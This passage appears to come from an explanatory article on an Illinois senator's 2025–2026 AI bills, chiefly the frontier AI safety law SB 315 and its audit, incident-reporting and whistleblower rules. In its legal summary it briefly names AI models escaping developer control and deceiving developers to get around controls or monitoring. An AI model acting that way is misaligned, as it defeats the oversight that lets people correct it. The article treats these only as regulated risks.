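The other bill, SB 1929, was her own. It dealt with provenance data, which is information attached to content that records where it came from and whether AI made or changed it. The right to sue in her earlier bills helps a victim only after a fake has spread, and only if the victim can find out who spread it. Provenance data could help anyone who sees an image to check it first, as long as the data stay attached to the file. The bill also more directly addressed the question she had raised in 2023 about how people can tell what is true.

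SB 1929 missed a deadline and went back to the Assignments Committee on April 11, 2025. Edly-Allen tried again in 2026 with SB 3263.

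## The 2026 AI bills and the safety law SB 315

### Bills filed in early 2026

SB 3263, Edly-Allen's second attempt at a provenance law, was one of four AI bills she filed on February 3, 2026. It would have required AI companies to put a provenance label in every image, video or audio clip their tools created and to offer the public a free tool for reading the labels, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3263* (2026). Large online platforms and camera makers would also have had duties. The bill never left committee, and on May 22 it went back to the Assignments Committee.

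Two of the other bills dealt with frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. SB 3261 would have required large chatbot companies and the developers of these models to publish and follow a plan for public safety and child protection. It also provided for whistleblower protections and outside audits (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3261*, 2026). Daniel Didech, a Democratic representative from Buffalo Grove, sponsored a House bill with the same title and summary (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*).

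SB 3312 would have required large frontier developers, but not chatbot companies, to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and report serious incidents to the state's emergency management agency. It would also have created a consortium to build ILCompute, a public cloud computing resource, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3312* (2026). The bill went back to the Assignments Committee on May 22, a day after the Senate passed SB 315, which had the same title and much the same purpose.

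SB 3262 covered companion chatbots, which hold long, personal conversations with a user. The bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Companion Artificial Intelligence Protection Act* (2026), would have banned several ways of keeping people talking unless an adult user turned them on. Chatbots would have been barred from giving rewards on an unpredictable schedule to maximize the time people spent with them, and from sending messages of loneliness or guilt when someone tried to leave. Companies would also have needed a plan for users who mentioned suicide, and some injured users could have sued. The bill was still in committee after May 22, according to LegiList's *SB 3262* (2026).

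The Senate instead advanced SB 316, a chatbot bill led by Laura Ellman, a Democratic senator from Naperville. Both bills required chatbots to respond to signs of suicidal thinking and to remind users that they were talking to a machine. Ellman's bill required the reminder at the start and at least every three hours, while Edly-Allen's required it constantly on screen in text chats and every 30 minutes in other formats. SB 316 also covered sexually explicit material for minors, according to Schweikert's *Senate Democrats introduce bills to regulate artificial intelligence* (2026). Edly-Allen's bill went further on manipulative design.

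On February 5 Edly-Allen filed SB 3590, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Product Liability Act* (2026). The bill would have let people harmed by an AI product sue its developer for carelessness in its design, warnings or safety promises. It covered harm from before it took effect, as long as the lawsuit came afterward. The bill was still in a subcommittee in April, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3590* (2026). Rachel Ventura, a Democratic senator from Joliet, was the lead sponsor of a similar bill, and Edly-Allen was a chief co-sponsor, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3502* (2026).

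Edly-Allen's SB 3901 would have amended the state's marriage act to require courts to check whether evidence in divorce, child support and similar cases might be AI-generated. The summary in the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3901* (2026) limits the check to cases where one side asks for it, but the text of the bill contains no such limit. The bill died in committee on May 22, according to LegiScan's *IL SB3901* (2026).

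The other is SJRCA 9, a proposed amendment to the state constitution on "artificial persons," meaning corporations and other legal entities, not AI systems. The Illinois General Assembly's *Senate Joint Resolution Constitutional Amendment SC0009* (2026) would have revoked all their powers under state law and then restored them, except the power to take part in elections and ballot campaigns. Ventura promoted a similar amendment as a limit on corporate influence, according to The Chicagoland Journal's *Ventura Pushes Constitutional Amendment to Limit Corporate Influence in Elections*. Edly-Allen's amendment went to the Assignments Committee on February 2 and was still there in April, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SJRCA 9* (2026).

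### The AI and Social Media subcommittee

Most of these bills went to the Senate's three-member AI and Social Media subcommittee. Its members are Bill Cunningham, a Chicago Democrat who chairs it; Cristina Castro, a Democrat; and Sue Rezin, a Republican, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *Senate AI and Social Media*. Edly-Allen is not a member, so she could present her bills there but not vote on them. SB 2996, on election advertising, was not among the bills the General Assembly listed for the subcommittee in March.

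The subcommittee compared dozens of proposals at its hearings. On April 9 Edly-Allen presented SB 3261, SB 3262 and SB 3312, as Cutinello reported in *Illinois Senate subcommittee holds hearing on legislation to regulate AI* (2026). Scott Wisor, policy director of the Secure AI Project, a nonprofit that supports AI regulation, testified that at least three leading companies had disclosed, based on their own safety tests, that their models might give novices meaningful help in building biological weapons.

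Cunningham had his own frontier model bill, SB 3444, which Cutinello described as an initiative of OpenAI. It would have protected developers from liability for critical harms if they had published a safety protocol and a transparency report and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Developers could also have met the publication requirement by accepting the European Union's safety rules or making an agreement with a federal agency. The bill went back to the Assignments Committee on May 22, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026).

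Edly-Allen's SB 3590 would have given injured people a clearer way to sue over careless design, while SB 3444 would have blocked many claims for the worst harms, including those based on ordinary carelessness. SB 315 included neither provision.

### How SB 315 passed

SB 315 began as a shell bill that Senate President Don Harmon filed in January 2025. It cleared committee that March but missed a deadline in April and went back to the Assignments Committee. The Senate revived it in May 2026. Edly-Allen filed an amendment with the new text on May 11 and became chief sponsor the next day, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The bill had already passed its early stages, so it was close to a final Senate vote, which mattered because less than three weeks of the session remained.

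Senate Democrats announced the bill on May 13 as part of an eight-bill package on AI and consumer protection. That day, a representative of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, testified in support, and the Executive Committee approved the new text 13 to 0. But John Curran, the Senate Republican leader, had doubts about the audits, complaining that nothing in the bill would stop "my next-door neighbor" from serving as an auditor, as Schweikert reported in *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (2026).

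Edly-Allen filed three more amendments between May 19 and May 21. They specified who could conduct an audit, what it should include and how to protect company secrets. They also moved a 2027 deadline to 2028 and required large developers to file disclosure statements and pay fees. The changes drew on requests from the state emergency management agency, Wisor's group, Anthropic and Senate Republicans, according to Schweikert.

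The Senate passed the bill 52 to 5 on May 21, and all five no votes came from Republicans. Didech led it in the House, which passed it 110 to 0 on May 27, sixteen days after Edly-Allen filed the first amendment. Curran and Tony McCombie, the House Republican leader, signed on as co-sponsors. Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill on July 6, and it became Public Act 104-0538.

### What the law requires

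The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A company that trains such a model is a frontier developer. If the company and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, it is a large frontier developer. Most of the act's duties apply to large frontier developers.

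The law is mainly about catastrophic risk. This means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things:

- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
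- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- escaping the control of its developer or user

The Act doesn't count risks from information that is already publicly available elsewhere or from lawful activities of the federal government. It also doesn't treat a fall in a company's share price as property damage. Dougherty's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) gives the damage threshold as $1 million, but the Act sets it at $1 billion.

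The duties begin on different dates. The framework and audit rules start a year after the law takes effect, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

| Duty | Who must comply | Starts |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a transparency report with each new model | All frontier developers | January 1, 2027 |
| Report critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | January 1, 2027 |
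| Protect whistleblowers | All frontier developers | January 1, 2027 |
| File a disclosure statement and pay fees | Large frontier developers | January 1, 2027 |
| Publish and follow a safety framework | Large frontier developers | January 1, 2028 |
| Get an independent audit every year | Large frontier developers | January 1, 2028, or 90 days after becoming large, if later |

In the framework, a company has to explain how it tests for dangerous capabilities, reduces the risks, protects unreleased models from theft and responds to incidents. It must also cover the models it uses internally. This matters because a company may use a powerful model long before releasing it. Large developers also have to send the state summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months.

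The company chooses its own thresholds and safeguards, but it can be fined for not following them. The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law's framework and transparency rules, and examines its internal controls. Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment can't depend on the result. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

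Developers must report a critical safety incident to the emergency management agency and the attorney general within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it happened. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Most incidents the law lists involve harm that has already occurred. The main exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

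The public will learn fairly little from these reports, because they are exempt from the state's Freedom of Information Act and the agency will publish only anonymized, combined information about them, starting by January 2029.

The whistleblower rules protect employees whose job is to deal with the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees can report a violation of the Act, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, to the government or to certain people within the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give the person who made the report monthly updates. For other employees, the law adds a ban on retaliation to the state's general Whistleblower Act.

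The main penalties apply to large developers and are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Only the attorney general can sue for them. These are modest sums for companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The Act gives injured people no new right to sue, but it doesn't change their rights under other laws.

### Edly-Allen's case for the law

Edly-Allen mainly argued that the state should act before a disaster. After the Senate vote, she called AI "like the 'Wild Wild West' with little to no guardrails in place." She said the bill balanced "the great promise of AI with its possible peril" and would put safeguards in place "before a preventable catastrophe occurs," according to Illinois Senate Democrats.

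She made the same case throughout. When Illinois Senate Democrats announced the package, they quoted her as saying that the bill was "not about stopping innovation," and she used the same words in May after the Senate vote and again in July. In her statement on the House vote, included in MLex's *Illinois Democrat celebrates passage of state AI safety bill* (2026), she repeated that Illinois could "lead the nation by setting clear expectations."

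At the signing, she spoke of AI "curing disease" and transforming research, but said the state had "a responsibility to confront the catastrophic risks," according to Illinois Senate Democrats. This was a clear change from 2023, when she focused on harm to individuals. She said little about how a catastrophe might happen, and came closest with a twist on an old proverb, which Dougherty reported: "Teach AI to fish, though, and it might just empty the whole river." The joke describes a system that pursues a harmless goal to a destructive extreme. This resembles the loss of control covered by the law, but doesn't explain why she thinks it is likely.

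Didech gave more concrete examples at the signing, saying there had already been an "AI-inspired mass shooting" and that attackers had used AI systems against a municipal water utility. Such cases support the general worry about misuse, though only a very large incident meets the law's definition of a catastrophe.

The law closely followed the frontier AI laws that California and New York passed in 2025, so her caucus was only partly right to call it "the first of its kind in the country." The new element is the annual independent audit, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Dougherty noted that New York's law required just one audit, when a developer first became large enough to qualify.

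Edly-Allen seems to have said little publicly about AI since the signing. As of November 19, Illinois Senate Democrats had posted no releases about AI under her name since July 6. The most recent release under her name, from August, was about a new law on support for young people leaving the juvenile justice system.

### Critics and supporters

Jeremy Kudon, head of the American Innovators Network, a coalition of startups and small AI companies, argued that the law would hurt small firms most. He called the audits an "expensive requirement" for startups with few or no lawyers, and said companies would spend scarce money on compliance instead of innovation. If he is right, the law would favor established companies that can absorb the cost. OpenAI, by contrast, argued that rules aimed at the most capable models would leave smaller companies free to grow.

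The text mostly supports OpenAI on audits. A startup needs an audit only if it trains a frontier model and, with its affiliates, has more than $500 million in annual revenue. Kudon replied that this was "not that much money" in a fast-growing industry, so the threshold may apply to more companies over time, though a company that reaches it can presumably afford a lawyer.

Kudon had a better point about the definition of a frontier model. Because later fine-tuning counts toward the total, a small company that adapts someone else's very large open model could arguably become a frontier developer. It would then have to publish transparency reports, report incidents and protect whistleblowers. These duties are much lighter than an audit, and the Act's main fines don't apply to small developers. Still, the Act could have been clearer about who it covers.

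TechNet, the industry group that had worked with Edly-Allen on the 2024 digital replica law, objected to the audits for a different reason. Its representative Ninia Linero said in committee on May 20 that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certifications. The amendments addressed Curran's complaint about the neighbor by requiring auditors to show competence and have experience working with technical experts. They didn't fully address Linero's objection, because the Act refers to "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" but doesn't name a standard for auditing AI safety. The 2028 start date gives auditors some time to develop one.

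Other critics thought the law did too little. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at a University of Pennsylvania lab that studies the ethics and regulation of AI, called the bill a positive development but said its requirements were modest for such a powerful technology. Iwry worried that they could become the long-term norm instead of a step toward stronger rules, according to Schweikert.

Wisor, who helped shape the bill, pointed out that a company could write a weak framework, follow it exactly and pass its audit while releasing a dangerous model. Wisor wanted outside experts to evaluate the risks themselves and judge when a model is ready for release, Dougherty reported. The law requires companies to assess catastrophic risks and describe how they reduce them, but it sets no level of risk at which they must hold a model back, which is probably its most serious limitation.

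When the package came out, Edly-Allen agreed that it was "not one and done" and said legislators would have to "come back and retool," according to Schweikert.

### Federal pressure on state AI laws

In December 2025, President Donald Trump signed an executive order discouraging states from "excessive" AI regulation, with possible consequences including the loss of federal broadband funding. Industry representatives urged Illinois to wait for Congress, saying companies would find it hard to follow different rules in each state. At the April hearing, TechNet's Jarrett Catlin warned that Illinois could become a "compliance outlier" and that some companies might stop operating there.

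Illinois Democrats answered that Congress was doing almost nothing. Cunningham said they would act "regardless of those threats," and Edly-Allen said at the signing that they were "not willing to wait for Congress to act." They hoped that following California and New York would avoid a patchwork of rules and create a national standard in practice, because they estimated that the three states made up about 40 percent of the US AI market.

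OpenAI accepted this approach. Its representative Caitlin Niedermeyer told the subcommittee in April that the federal government was still best placed to lead, but that the three states could help set a national direction with matching laws. Kudon objected that Illinois had broken with that plan by adding annual audits. The audits make the Illinois law stricter, but a developer can comply with both it and similar laws elsewhere. Because the largest companies offer the same models nationwide, Illinois may in effect have set a national audit rule for them.

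The Act also requires the emergency management agency to designate any federal law, regulation or guidance that has a similar purpose and is at least roughly as strict on incident reporting and audits. A developer can then choose to follow the federal version, and breaking it counts as a violation of the Illinois law. This makes it easier for companies to deal with both governments. These conditions don't bind Congress, which could still override the state law.
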